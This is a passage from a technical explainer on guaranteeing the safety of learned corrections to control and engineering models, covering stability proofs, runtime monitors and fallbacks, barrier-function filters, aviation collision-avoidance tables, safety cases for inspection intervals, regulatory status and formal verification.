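where Δ is the model error. The formula is a small-gain test for the feedback that the model error creates. In the example, Δ has a gain of 0.05 and the real base loop has a gain of 1 / (1 − 0.95) = 20, so the network's gain must be below 1 / (0.05 × 21) ≈ 0.95.

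The table gives the theorem's results for other errors in the same model. The last column shows where the loop stops settling when the network simply multiplies the gap by a positive number.

| Real multiplier (model uses 0.90) | Theorem guarantees stability below | Loop stops settling at |
|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | 8.3 | 9 |
| 0.92 | 3.7 | 4 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 0.98 | 0.245 | 0.25 |

The theorem's limits are close to the true ones here, but much too cautious for a network that pushes the other way. The limit on the network disappears as the model error approaches zero. Furieri and colleagues point out that an ordinary small-gain test would restrict the correction even with a perfect model.

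The researchers also tested trained controllers on vehicles 10% lighter or heavier than in the model, and the vehicles still settled at their targets. But they did not check the theorem's condition, because calculating the gain of the model error is cumbersome for nonlinear systems. The tests therefore support stability at those two mass errors but do not prove it for every mass in between. An engineer who needs a proof has to establish a limit on the model error first, then set the network's gain based on that limit.

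### What stability leaves out

A stable loop can still break limits on position, speed or force. In one experiment, Furieri and colleagues allowed vehicles to overshoot their targets vertically by at most 0.1. The stability guarantee applied whether or not training penalized overshooting, but the trained vehicles broke the limit 67.49% of the time without the penalty and 5.43% of the time with it.

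Force limits can also undermine the stability proof. Suppose the network commands a force of 50, but the motor can supply only 10. If the model is given 50 as the applied force, the gap between its prediction and the actual motion depends on the network's own command. The model therefore has to include the motor's limit. The base loop must also remain stable with that limit, and it may do so only near the target. For example, a weak motor can balance a pendulum that leans slightly, but it cannot lift one that has fallen too far.

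*Learning stabilising policies for constrained nonlinear systems* (2025) adds a projection that keeps the learned command within its permitted range. *Constrained Performance Boosting Control for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) trains the network to respect limits on states and commands. According to the second paper, guaranteed stability does not imply that the system will respect these limits or perform as well as possible. Both depend on whether the training method converges, which the paper does not yet prove.

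Performance needs separate evidence from stability, because a controller that throws the robot 50.9 from its target after a small bump can still be stable. Engineers should compare the corrected loop with the base controller on the measures that matter to users, such as overshoot, settling time and energy use, both on average and in the worst cases.

Faults can change the system so much that the stability proof no longer applies. If wear changes the robot's multiplier from 0.9 to 0.95, the base controller still brings the robot to its target, but more slowly. With a learned gain of 50, the same wear makes the loop unstable, even though the corrected system was provably stable when new. The base controller alone is stable for any multiplier up to 1, but engineers may never have written that margin down as a requirement. Engineers need to decide which faults the corrected system must survive,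 then include their effects in the model error before setting the network's gain.

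## Can a runtime monitor and a fallback carry the guarantee instead?

A runtime monitor and a fallback can guarantee safety without any proof about the learned component, as long as the fallback works from every state it might have to take over from. The monitor is a simple, checked program that watches the system as it runs, and the fallback is a trusted controller, often the base controller itself. This helps when engineers cannot build stability into the correction.

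Lui Sha described this arrangement in 2001 as the Simplex architecture. The learned controller normally runs the system, while the monitor repeatedly checks whether the system is about to leave the region from which the fallback can recover. If so, the monitor switches control to the fallback. Engineers call the general practice runtime assurance.

Some military jets already have a safeguard of this kind for human pilots. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) explains that automatic ground collision avoidance compares the aircraft's path with the terrain. When the system predicts a crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls the aircraft up.

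### What engineers have to prove

Suppose a learned controller drives a vehicle at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. The fallback is to brake at 5 m/s², after a delay of 0.2 s. The vehicle then needs

20 × 0.2 + 20² / (2 × 5) = 4 + 40 = 44 m

to stop, so the monitor must switch while the obstacle is at least 44 m away.

This assumes a steady speed until the brakes engage. If the monitor checks only every 0.1 s, up to 0.3 s can pass before braking begins, and the learned controller might accelerate at 3 m/s² during that time. The vehicle would cover 6.1 m, reach 20.9 m/s and need another 43.7 m to stop, so the monitor has to switch at about 50 m.

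Engineers have to prove that the monitor's measurements and calculations are right, that the fallback can recover from every state in which the switch can happen, and that the switch is fast enough. In this example, the brakes must achieve 5 m/s² on every road where the vehicle may drive. If a wet road allows only 3 m/s², the vehicle needs 71 m to stop, and after a switch at 44 m it would hit the obstacle at 12.6 m/s. Each extra tenth of a second of delay adds 2 m to the stopping distance.

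These proofs cover only the danger the monitor checks for. A vehicle that always stops before obstacles can still drift out of its lane. Unlike the novelty detectors described earlier, the monitor must act whenever recovery is about to become impossible, even in a familiar situation.

### Changing a command instead of replacing it

A switch discards the whole learned command, even when a small change would make it safe. A filter changes the command only as much as necessary. Many filters use a control barrier function h, which is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. For a system that moves in steps, a common condition is

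h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) × h(current state)

where γ is between 0 and 1. If h starts positive, it can shrink but never becomes negative.

Suppose a slow robot is 5 m from a wall, h is that distance, and γ is 0.4. The robot must be at least 3 m from the wall after the next step, so it may move up to 2 m closer. The filter leaves a 1.5 m command unchanged and reduces a 3 m command to 2 m.

This works because the robot can stop at once. The vehicle at 20 m/s can't, so its h has to be the distance to the obstacle minus its stopping distance. This h is positive at 60 m, zero at 44 m and negative at 30 m, even though the vehicle at 30 m hasn't hit anything. A filter therefore needs much the same proof as a switch, which is that from every state with h at or above zero, some available command keeps h from going negative.

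### Flight tests on an F-16

Singletary and colleagues tested a filter called Guardrails on the VISTA, an F-16 modified for flight research. It blends the pilot's command with a backup manoeuvre, usually a level 180° turn:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

λ = e^(−βh)

The filter keeps checking that the fallback would still work by simulating the backup manoeuvre from the aircraft's current state. The smallest safety margin along the simulated path is h. Far from any limit, λ is close to 0 and the pilot has control. As h falls to zero, λ rises to 1 and the backup takes full control. The constant β sets how early the backup begins to take over.

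In September 2024, the team flew 14 test points in five flights. The pilot tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. The aircraft stayed within its altitude limits and the permitted airspace, but the measured g-force exceeded its limits by fractions of a g. The code had limited the commanded g-force, but the real aircraft responded to commands in a more complicated way than the model did.

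When the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, the aircraft bounced gently up and down as control shifted between the pilot and the backup. A more aggressive blend would reduce the bouncing but leave the pilot with less control. The filter also intervened relatively far from the altitude floor, so it restricted some flying that was probably safe.

The model treats the aircraft as a point mass and ignores wind. Singletary and colleagues acknowledge that the safety assurances are "predicated on the choice of model". The mathematics covers learned controllers whose commands vary smoothly enough with the aircraft's state, but every test used a human pilot. The flights are therefore good evidence that such a filter can work on a fast aircraft, but only indirect evidence about learned controllers.

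### A learned correction inside the filter

If a simple model limits the filter, engineers can train a network to correct the model. Yu and Scheidegger (2025), in *PCARNN–DCBF*, do this for a filter that keeps a car inside a geofence, a virtual boundary on a map. Their model has the form

rate of change of x = [f(x) + Δf(x)] + [g(x) + Δg(x)]u

where x is the car's state and u its steering and braking command. The terms f and g come from a standard physics model, and networks supply Δf and Δg. Each command has a proportional effect on the predicted rate of change, which makes the smallest safe adjustment quick to calculate.

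The table shows driving-simulator results for two cars. The score runs from 0 to 1 and combines how accurately the filter recognised the need to act with how often its action kept the car inside. For the learned models, the table gives the best of the versions tested.

| Model inside the filter | Audi (electric) | Lincoln (petrol) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard physics | 0.850 | 0.832 |
| Physics with a different steering formula | 0.896 | 0.905 |
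| Physics with an unrestricted learned correction | 0.913 | 0.748 |
| Physics with a correction in the form above | 0.935 | 0.922 |

The filter performed worse on the Lincoln with the unrestricted correction than with the physics model alone. The best corrections performed only slightly better than the physics model with a different steering formula, though they caused fewer unnecessary interventions.

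None of these scores is a guarantee. The filter looks 0.3 s ahead, and with γ at 0.45 it lets the distance to the boundary shrink to 55% of its current value over that time. A car driving straight at the boundary at 20 m/s covers 6 m in 0.3 s, so the filter doesn't have to change the command until the car is 13.3 m away. With the brakes in the earlier example, the car needs 44 m to stop. Yu and Scheidegger acknowledge that the look-ahead time is an engineering choice and that they have no formal proof that a safe command will always remain available.

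The filter can also relax the boundary requirement, with a large penalty, so that its optimisation always has a solution. The design's fallback is to brake hard when there is no solution, so the relaxation should keep the fallback from ever triggering. A safer design would brake whenever the filter has to relax the requirement.

Even with these problems fixed, the guarantee would depend on the learned model's error. Suppose the filter requires a predicted distance of at least 1 m from the boundary. If the prediction is wrong by at most 0.4 m, the car stays at least 0.6 m inside, but if it can be wrong by 1.5 m, the car may be half a metre outside. Engineers therefore need an error bound that holds wherever the filter operates, including on ice if the car may drive there. Yu and Scheidegger limit how steeply parts of the learned correction can change, but a correction that changes gradually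 can still be wrong.

An allowance for model error can also remove the benefit of learning. In a study of robot arms, Cirrincione and Fagiolini (2026), in *Learned Lyapunov Certificates for Safe Residual Reinforcement Learning on Euler–Lagrange Systems*, add a learned torque to an established adaptive controller. Their filter makes a learned Lyapunov function fall at every moment. For a single joint, the condition on the torque τ is

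bτ ≤ c − Lδ

where b and c depend on the arm's state, δ bounds the model's error, and L is the steepest slope of the Lyapunov function.

The version of the system that performed well was the one whose proof assumes a perfect model. With no allowance for model error, it reduced tracking error by 41% on a simulated two-joint arm carrying 0.4 kg, and by 24% when friction was five times higher. With the allowance, Lδ, set to 0.5, tracking error was 6% and 13% higher than with the adaptive controller alone. By the paper's cautious estimate, L could be as high as 600, so an allowance of 0.5 might cover only model errors below 0.001.

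### Replacing a table but keeping the difficult entries

When a network only has to copy a trusted program, engineers can find its mistakes before deployment. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, looks up advice such as "weak left" or "strong right" in tables that take up more than 2 GB, too much for current aircraft computers. According to *Reluplex* (2017), the tables can be replaced by 45 small networks that take up less than 3 MB in total.

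However, the networks do not always give the same advice as the tables. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) finds that the five networks it examines are much less accurate where the aircraft needs to turn than where it is clear of conflict. A network can therefore have high average accuracy and still make errors in the most dangerous situations.

Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021) proposed a hybrid that keeps part of the original table. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Before deployment, engineers divide the possible situations into boxes. A formal tool checks whether the network always agrees with the table within each box, and the engineers keep the table's entries for every box where the tool can't confirm this. In flight, the system checks whether the current situation lies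 in a box whose entries were kept, and uses the table if it does and the network if it doesn't.

This monitor need not predict whether a fallback can recover in time. Wherever the check is complete, the hybrid gives the same advice as the table, so the aircraft flies the same way. Evidence about the table's behaviour in flight therefore applies to the hybrid, but the hybrid also repeats any mistakes in the table. The network saves memory but cannot improve the advice. The 2021 check covered only part of the problem, with fixed aircraft speeds and one value for the time to closest approach.

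Christensen and colleagues built their own version for simplified horizontal and vertical systems. They compared the networks with the tables at every grid point and stored the table's answer wherever a network differed. This verifies each system against every table entry, which is useful evidence under aviation rules. The networks matched the tables at 99.65% of points in the horizontal system and 97.77% in the vertical one. With the stored answers, the systems took up about 5 MB and 234 MB.

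The guarantee holds only at the grid points. In flight, this version moves each measurement to the nearest point, while the original tables interpolate between points, so the two can give different advice. The sizes are also a poor guide to those of a real system, because each part of the simplified horizontal system has 53,792 points, while the full ACAS Xu would need about 1.2 billion at similar spacing.

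### Inheriting the ability to reach a goal

A fallback can also guarantee that a system eventually reaches its goal. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, November 2026) presents a method for this called CALF-Wrapper, which combines a learned policy with a fallback already known to reach the goal and stay there.

The learned policy comes with a critic, a network that estimates the total future reward from the current state. The wrapper stores one of these estimates as a benchmark. When the current estimate exceeds the benchmark by at least a threshold ν, the wrapper uses the learned policy and raises the benchmark to the new estimate. Otherwise it uses the fallback, except that it still picks the learned policy with a probability that decays over time.

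If the fallback reaches the goal from every possible state with at least some stated probability, the wrapper reaches it with at least the same probability. The proof also assumes that the critic's estimates have an upper limit, which the code enforces. The benchmark can therefore rise by ν only a finite number of times. The random turns also end, because their probabilities have a finite sum. After the learned policy's last turn, the fallback acts alone and reaches the goal with at least the stated probability.

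The critic does not have to be accurate. When Malaniya and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 200ν to its estimates, the most cautious version of the wrapper still reached the goal in every trial.

The table shows average rewards (higher is better) in four simulated tasks, using each task's best-trained policy and a fairly cautious setting. The wrapper and the fallback both reached the goal in all 100 trials of every task.

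| Task | Fallback alone | Wrapper | Steps taken by the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a pendulum upright | −373 | −203 | 84.7% |
| Swing up a pole on a cart | −763 | −481 | 84.8% |
| Steer an underwater vehicle to an opening | −660 | −498 | 83.4% |
| Collect a moving treasure, then reach a goal | −30 | 33 | 55.7% |

In the first three tasks, the learned policy alone received rewards of −341, −625 and −539 and reached the goal in 77%, 92% and 100% of trials. In the treasure task, its reward did not differ significantly from the wrapper's.

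The theorem guarantees that the system will eventually reach the goal, but it may get there too late. In the pendulum task, the cap is 0 and ν is about 0.0155. If the critic's estimate starts at −100, the benchmark could rise more than 6,000 times before reaching the cap, but a trial lasts only 200 steps. In the treasure task, the system reached the goal within the time limit in only 6% of trials under a setting that gave the learned policy more turns.

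The theorem also does not cover what happens on the way to the goal. A delivery robot could hit a parked car and still satisfy the theorem by reaching the right address. The underwater vehicle is supposed to avoid a contaminated zone. When the wrapper used a poorly trained policy, the vehicle still reached the opening every time, but the wrapper's reward was −1,889, almost three times as bad as the fallback's. Malaniya and colleagues state that their results do not establish collision avoidance or any other safety limit.

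### When the safeguard acts too often

If a monitor overrules the learned controller most of the time, learning may add little. Cirrincione and Fagiolini's filter intervened about 9% of the time during training on an ideal two-joint arm, and 36% of the time on a simulated seven-joint arm. On the larger arm, tracking error was 1.7% higher than with the base controller alone, but that controller had an exact model of the arm, so learning had little to improve. The 70% intervention rate mentioned earlier comes from their companion paper on the same method.

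Even when the intervention rate is high, a few well-timed commands from the learned policy can improve performance. In the pendulum task, the fallback controlled 85% of the steps, yet the wrapper earned much more reward than either controller alone. Teams should therefore report the intervention rate together with the performance of the fallback alone. If the fallback does as well as the wrapper, the learned controller adds cost and risk without any benefit.

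### When the monitor measures wrongly

The monitor's calculation can be correct and still lead to a crash if a sensor is wrong. Suppose the vehicle's speed sensor reads 19 m/s when the true speed is 20 m/s. The monitor calculates a stopping distance of

19 × 0.2 + 19² / (2 × 5) = 39.9 m

and switches about 4 m too late. The vehicle hits the obstacle at 6.4 m/s. If engineers know that the reading is never more than 1 m/s too low, they can add 1 m/s to it before the calculation. At a reading of 20 m/s, the monitor would then switch at 48.3 m.

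Engineers need a similar bound for every measurement the monitor uses. Yu and Scheidegger, for example, leave errors in the car's measured position to future work. If the learned controller and the monitor share a sensor, one fault can cause a dangerous command and prevent the monitor from detecting the danger. Separate sensors reduce this risk, though fog or ice may affect both.

### When the safeguard destabilises the system

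A filter can itself send a dangerous command. For a single joint, Cirrincione and Fagiolini's filter changes the torque by

(bτ − c) / b

whenever bτ exceeds c. If the excess is 0.05 and b is 0.1, the torque changes by 0.5. If b is 0.001, it changes by 50. The paper attributes one of its worst results to this effect: when the two-joint arm carried no load, average tracking error rose from 0.5 to 22.1 radians. Limiting the torque would prevent such jumps, but the filter could then no longer always meet its condition. Its proof assumes that the motors can deliver whatever torque it calculates.

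Switching between two stable controllers can also make a system unstable. Suppose p is a position error and q is a speed error, in suitable units. At each step, the learned controller sets the new p to 2q and the new q to 0. The fallback sets the new p to 0 and the new q to 2p. Either controller alone removes both errors within two steps, but alternating between them can double the error at every step.

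Suppose the monitor alternates between the two controllers, starting with the fallback at p = 1 and q = 0. After one step, p is 0 and q is 2. After a second step, under the learned controller, p is 4 and q is 0. The error quadruples every two steps.

Engineers can prevent this by making the monitor keep the fallback in control for a minimum time after each switch. In this example, two steps are enough to remove the error. For a real system, they have to derive the time from the behaviour of both controllers, or require a separate check before returning control to the learned one. A longer minimum time gives more protection, but each false alarm then keeps the learned controller out of use for longer.

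## What must a safety case for the corrected system show?

A safety case for a corrected system must show that the decisions people base on the corrected output are safe. The base model's old safety case supplies part of this argument, but it usually doesn't justify the benefit people want from the correction.

Suppose a program calculates the stress in an aircraft wing joint from records of weight, speed and turbulence. Maintenance planners use the result to decide how often to inspect the joint for fatigue cracks, which grow with each flight, and the regulator has approved this use. The operator has fitted strain gauges to 20 aircraft and found that the program usually predicts too much stress. The operator now wants a neural network to correct the prediction for every aircraft in the fleet, so that gently flown aircraft need fewer inspections.

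The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) describes a similar idea for corrosion in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning. Operators now inspect aircraft for corrosion at fixed intervals, which they occasionally adjust. A learned model would estimate the corrosion in each area of each aircraft from its exposure to rain, pollutants and de-icing fluid, so planners could schedule some areas for earlier inspection and others for later.

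### The original argument

The case for the uncorrected program supports one main claim, that inspectors get at least two chances to find a crack before the joint could fail. Laboratory tests show that at a stress of 100 MPa, a crack takes 12,000 flights to grow from the smallest size that inspectors reliably find to a dangerous size. This growth time is inversely proportional to the cube of the stress. Flight tests show that the actual stress is at most 5% above the prediction. If the program predicts 100 MPa, the growth time is therefore at least

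12,000 / 1.05³ ≈ 10,400 flights

Planners schedule an inspection every 5,000 flights. If a crack becomes detectable just after one inspection, the next two come 5,000 and 10,000 flights later, before the crack becomes dangerous.

For a gently flown aircraft, the network lowers the prediction to 90 MPa. The same calculation gives

12,000 / (0.9 × 1.05)³ ≈ 14,200 flights

so planners could inspect every 7,000 flights. But if the network is wrong and the actual stress is 105 MPa, the crack becomes dangerous after 10,400 flights, and inspectors get only one chance to find it.

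The table shows how the correction affects each claim in the original case.

| Claim | Evidence | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| The program solves its equations correctly | Test problems with known solutions | Stands if the program is unchanged |
| Actual stress is at most 5% above the prediction | Strain gauges on test flights | Stands for the base prediction, lapses for the corrected one |
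| Cracks grow at the stated rate | Laboratory tests | Stands if the tests covered stresses as low as the corrected ones |
| Inspectors find cracks above the stated size | Trials on cracked samples | Stands |
| Aircraft fly in the conditions covered by the flight tests | Flight records | Needs new evidence that flights also resemble the network's training data |
| No joint has failed in service | Fleet records | Stands for inspections every 5,000 flights, lapses for longer intervals |
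| Inspectors get two chances to find a crack | All of the above | Stands at 5,000 flights, lapses at 7,000 |

All these claims also have a context, which here is one aircraft type, one joint, one inspection method and version 4.2 of the program.

The longer interval depends on the 5% allowance, which the team cannot simply reuse. The flight tests established that allowance for a program that usually overestimates stress, and the network removes that overestimate, as in the offshore platform example.

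### A new argument for a longer interval

The new safety case can start from the base program if that program is unchanged and the aircraft stay within its validated domain. The old test results then still apply to the base prediction, and planners can always return to a safe 5,000-flight schedule.

The team then adds a limit in ordinary code outside the network, which keeps the corrected stress from falling more than 10% below the base prediction. This makes the longest inspection interval for this joint 7,000 flights. Even if the network is completely wrong, a crack would still take at least 10,400 flights to become dangerous, so inspectors get one chance to find it, though a second chance depends on the network.

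The safety case has to show that the training data cover the conditions in which the network will operate, which EASA calls the operational design domain. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for specifying this domain by the range and distribution of each input, which engineers can then compare with the data.

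Data can cover the full range of each input but contain very few flights that combine the extremes. Suppose 2% of flights are near the maximum weight and 1% meet severe turbulence. If the two are independent, only 0.02% of flights, or 10 in 50,000, combine them, and these are the flights that load the joint most.

Tests of the corrected system should cover the whole process, from flight record to inspection date, on aircraft that supplied no training data. Flights by the same aircraft share its gauges, repairs and routes, so 50,000 flights by 20 aircraft provide only 20 independent cases of anything that differs between aircraft. If the actual stress stays within 5% of the corrected prediction on 20 new aircraft chosen at random, this shows, at 95% confidence, only that the error exceeds 5% on fewer than 14% of aircraft.

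Engineers commonly measure how thoroughly they have tested ordinary aviation software by recording which parts of the code their tests exercise. This measure does not help for a neural network. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage.

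The case must also show that the system can detect unfamiliar inputs and fall back to the base prediction for those aircraft. The network's own confidence is not enough for this. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model can be wrong with high confidence in conditions it was not trained on.

Detection must also come early enough. Suppose planners discover, 6,000 flights after the last inspection, that an aircraft has been flying outside the training data all along. The 5,000-flight inspection is already overdue. They can inspect at once, but the following inspection would come at 11,000 flights, when a crack could already be dangerous. To keep both chances of finding a crack in time, planners must check the flight records before the aircraft reaches 5,000 flights. Similarly, a runtime monitor must act while the fallback can still recover.

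### Assuring the network or only its limit

A team can treat the network's output as untrusted and prove only that the code limits the correction. If the code never lets the corrected stress fall below the base prediction, the network can shorten the inspection interval but not lengthen it. For example, if the network raises the prediction from 100 to 108 MPa, the crack growth time falls to about 8,200 flights, and planners schedule inspections every 4,000 flights. The claim that inspectors get two chances to find a crack holds whatever the network does, so the team needs no evidence about the network's accuracy.

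Extra inspections can do some harm. EASA mentions damage that people cause while getting access to the structure, so the team might also set a minimum interval between inspections.

A limit alone cannot justify a longer interval. If the network lowers the prediction to 90 MPa and nobody trusts its output, the only proven fact about the actual stress is still that it is at most 105 MPa. The allowance above the corrected prediction has to grow from 5% to

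105 / 90 − 1 ≈ 17%

which brings the growth time back to 10,400 flights and the interval back to 5,000. A tighter or looser limit gives the same result. The operator can still use an untrusted network to decide which aircraft to inspect first, as long as each one has its inspection within 5,000 flights.

EASA's concept paper contains a real design with a limit of this kind. Learned models help set the distance between landing aircraft by predicting how long the following aircraft will take to fly the final approach, with a buffer for uncertainty. The system never shows controllers a distance below the fixed minimum for radar separation, however wrong the predictions are.

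However, the radar minimum does not fully protect the following aircraft from the turbulent wake of the one ahead, because the wake spacing comes from the learned models. Suppose the radar minimum is 3 nautical miles and avoiding the wake requires 5. A wrong prediction could give a spacing of 4, which meets the minimum but is too close. The safety case therefore still needs evidence about the learned models to cover the wake hazard, even though the radar minimum is enough to cover collision.

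Grosvenor and colleagues, who work for a company that builds automation for engineering and space operations, use a stronger check. In their design, learned models propose actions, proposals can be rejected under a set of hard limits, and the final decision is based on validated physics. This suits a task such as setting up a fluid simulation, where a trusted solver can test the proposal. It does not work for correcting the solver's own errors. If corrections to the wing program's stress values were judged by the program itself, every useful one would be rejected.

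The alternative is to assure the network itself. EASA calls this learning assurance, which means systematically finding and correcting errors in the learning process until there is enough confidence that the learned part meets its requirements and works on new data. For the wing joint, the main requirement is that the actual stress is at most 5% above the corrected prediction.

Combining the two strategies greatly reduces the evidence needed about the network. Suppose each inspection has a 90% chance of finding a crack, independently of the others. Two inspections miss it 1% of the time, and one misses it 10% of the time. If the correction is wrong on a share q of aircraft, and the limit always leaves one inspection, the overall chance of missing a crack is at most

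(1 − q) × 1% + q × 10%

If q is 14%, the highest rate that the 20-aircraft test does not rule out, the risk is about 2.3%, more than twice the original. To keep the risk below 1.1%, the team has to show that q is below about 1.1%, which requires testing about 270 aircraft without a failure. Without the limit, a wrong correction might leave no inspection before the crack is dangerous. The team would then have to show that q is below about 0.1%, which requires testing about 3,000 aircraft without a failure.

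The team can assure only the limit if the safety claim holds for every output the limit allows. If the benefit depends on the correction being right, as with a longer interval, the team also has to assure the network.

### When either part changes

A correction fits the errors of one version of the base model, so a change to either part means the safety case must be reviewed. Suppose version 4.3 of the wing program removes some of the overestimate and predicts 96 MPa instead of 100 MPa for the gently flown aircraft. The old network still subtracts 10%, which gives 86.4 MPa, and planners extend the inspection interval to 8,000 flights. If the actual stress is 94 MPa, a crack becomes dangerous after about 14,400 flights. The new pair of versions gives only one inspection before then, at 8,000 flights, while the old pair gave two, at 7,000 and 14,000.

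The upgrade made the program more accurate, and the correction stayed within its 10% limit, so checking the two separately would have missed the problem. The same thing happened to the weather forecast whose correction kept subtracting a bias that an upgrade had removed.

The safety case must therefore record the exact versions of the program, the network, the limit and the detector of unfamiliar inputs, along with the computer and software that run them. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA's guidance requires an impact analysis when the computing platform changes, and earlier certification does not automatically carry over. A new computer might require only rerunning stored test cases. A new version of the wing program requires rechecking the network's accuracy and usually retraining it.

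Medical regulators offer one way to handle expected changes. In the United States, the maker of a medical device can ask the Food and Drug Administration to authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. The maker can then make those changes without a new application, but other changes may need one.

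A similar plan for the wing joint could allow the operator to retrain the network each year on new gauge data, with the same inputs and the same 10% limit. The plan would set the pass mark in advance. Whenever the base program changes, planners would have to return to the 5,000-flight schedule until the new pair passes. These medical rules do not apply to aircraft, so an aviation regulator would have to agree to the plan separately.

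The plan should also restrict repeated attempts. A network that is wrong on 10% of aircraft has a 12% chance of passing a test on 20 aircraft without a failure. If the operator trains ten such networks and tests each on 20 different aircraft, the chance that at least one passes is about 73%. Reporting only the successful test would make that network look much safer than it is.

Once the corrected system is in service and planners inspect some aircraft less often, they collect less evidence about the ones for which an error in the correction matters most. The operator can counter this by keeping a random sample of these aircraft on the 5,000-flight schedule and comparing what inspectors find.

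### Where the rules stand

The main aviation, nuclear and engineering rules have no separate category for a network that corrects an approved model. A team has to fit the network and the model into rules written for conventional software, physical models or machine learning in general.

EASA's 2024 concept paper, which is non-binding guidance, divides a system into "traditional" parts, which follow existing standards, and machine-learning constituents, which need learning assurance. The wing program would presumably be traditional and the network a machine-learning constituent. For supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with known answers, EASA will not at first accept such constituents at the highest levels of criticality.

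The paper also restricts the strategy of assuring only the limit. A machine-learning constituent includes the ordinary code that processes the network's output, and EASA allows no reduction in assurance level for items inside the constituent. To argue that the network needs less strict assurance because a clip limits its errors, a team would therefore probably have to put the clip in a separate, traditional part of the system.

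Whether a software tool, such as a program for planning inspections, needs qualification (formal approval for its use) depends on how thoroughly people check its output. EASA (2026) told a conference of aviation authorities in September that a tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output without such checks, the organisation using the tool should qualify it to a level that matches the risk.

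EASA puts the corrosion system in its lowest category of AI because it only gives the maintenance engineer information and does not suggest an action or decision. The concept paper notes that people can always inspect an aircraft without a prompt from the system. Such inspections are a weak safeguard against an interval that is too long, because a hidden crack gives the engineer no reason to order one.

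In November 2025, EASA proposed formal specifications for trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07). Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning, and EASA will add reinforcement learning, hybrid systems and generative AI later. Comments closed in March 2026. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that, in September, EASA had not yet responded to the comments or issued a second proposal, which will apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. EASA's plan for this work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, includes continuing airworthiness, which covers maintenance, among those areas.

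In *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, Waller uses "hybrid AI" for systems that mix machine learning with approaches based on logic or stored knowledge, such as expert systems. A program that solves equations for stress is not clearly one of those approaches, so a supervised correction to it seems to fall within the current proposal. However, the proposal's general rules would apply only to the network, not to how it interacts with the program.

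The proposal does not cover a residual policy trained by reinforcement learning. EASA (2026) added reinforcement learning to its guidance in a draft third issue of the concept paper, published in June and open for comment until August.

The joint industry standard for machine learning in aircraft systems, ARP6983/ED-324, is also unfinished. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft in late October 2026, with a target of 31 December. EUROCAE plans a separate report on reinforcement learning for June 2027.

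The US Federal Aviation Administration assesses neural networks case by case. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it has agreed on a way to show compliance for a small network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The network replaces a slower algorithm, and errors have limited consequences because the pilot decides. The agency's initial approvals will cover only networks that stop learning before they enter service, so each retrained correction would count as a change.

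The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published a study in 2024 of how well its existing rules fit AI. The NRC reports that the study examined more than 500 regulatory guides and found the framework generally sufficient, though some areas need clearer guidance. Dennis (2025) reports in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* that 71 of the guides have potential gaps. The gap category "special computations" seems closest to a corrected physics code.

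The study recommended new guidance on data quality, tests for rare events, fail-safe design, and testing computations and predictions. It also found that existing AI standards from professional societies do not readily fill the gaps. Dennis notes that without guidance, applicants and reviewers find it hard to judge whether an application is complete. In September 2025, the NRC's working group favoured writing guidance for particular uses over new rulemaking.

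ASME's V&V 10, a standard on verification and validation in solid mechanics, applies to structural models like the wing program. ASME (2026) uses a fatigue test of a knee implant to illustrate its risk-based method for judging whether a model is credible enough for its use. ASME's VVUQ 50.1 guide covers a model's life from first requirements to retirement, including maintenance, where version coupling matters most.

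ASME also has a subcommittee on machine learning, and Machine Design lists standards for AI and for airframe structures among those still in development. The subcommittee's chair, NRC engineer Kaizer, presents a framework for judging learned models in *Credibility Assessment Framework for Machine Learned Models, Revisited*. For now, the team can use V&V 10 to support claims about the wing program, but it has to build its own argument that the program and the network are safe together.

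## What follows for AI wrapped around verified software?

The proof of a formally verified program still holds when AI is added around the program, but users may rely on something the proof does not cover. That risk depends on whether the AI prepares the program's input, alters its output, or makes proposals that verified code checks.

### What formal verification proves

Formal verification proves that a program meets its specification for every permitted input, under stated assumptions, whereas testing covers only the inputs that somebody tried. A computer checks each step of the proof.

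The seL4 kernel is a well-known example. A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls access to the processor and memory. seL4's developers proved that its C code behaves as the specification requires. For some processors they also verified the compiled binary, so nobody has to trust the compiler. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what they took for granted:

- About 340 lines of assembly code (on ARM processors) are correct.
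- The hardware works as the formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
- The kernel correctly manages the processor's caches, including its store of recent address translations.
- About 1,200 lines of boot code leave the kernel in the right starting state.
- The developers found every condition that the kernel's own memory accesses must meet. The proof assistant cannot confirm that their list is complete.
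- Devices that can write directly to memory are absent or do not overwrite the kernel.
- For the proof that secrets do not leak, the model includes every channel through which information can escape. The developers know that it leaves out timing, so this proof covers only the channels in the model.
- The rules of logic are consistent, and the proof assistant checked the proof correctly.

The developers consider the last assumption very unlikely to fail and expect any problems to come from the others.

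If an AI system runs on seL4, the theorem helps keep it out of other programs' memory. The theorem does not cover what the AI does with its own memory, such as working out a wrong medical recommendation.

### When AI prepares the input

Suppose a hospital has a program that calculates a dose as 15 mg per kilogram of body weight, up to 1,000 mg. Engineers have proved that it does this for every weight from 3 to 150 kg. For a 20 kg child, it returns 300 mg.

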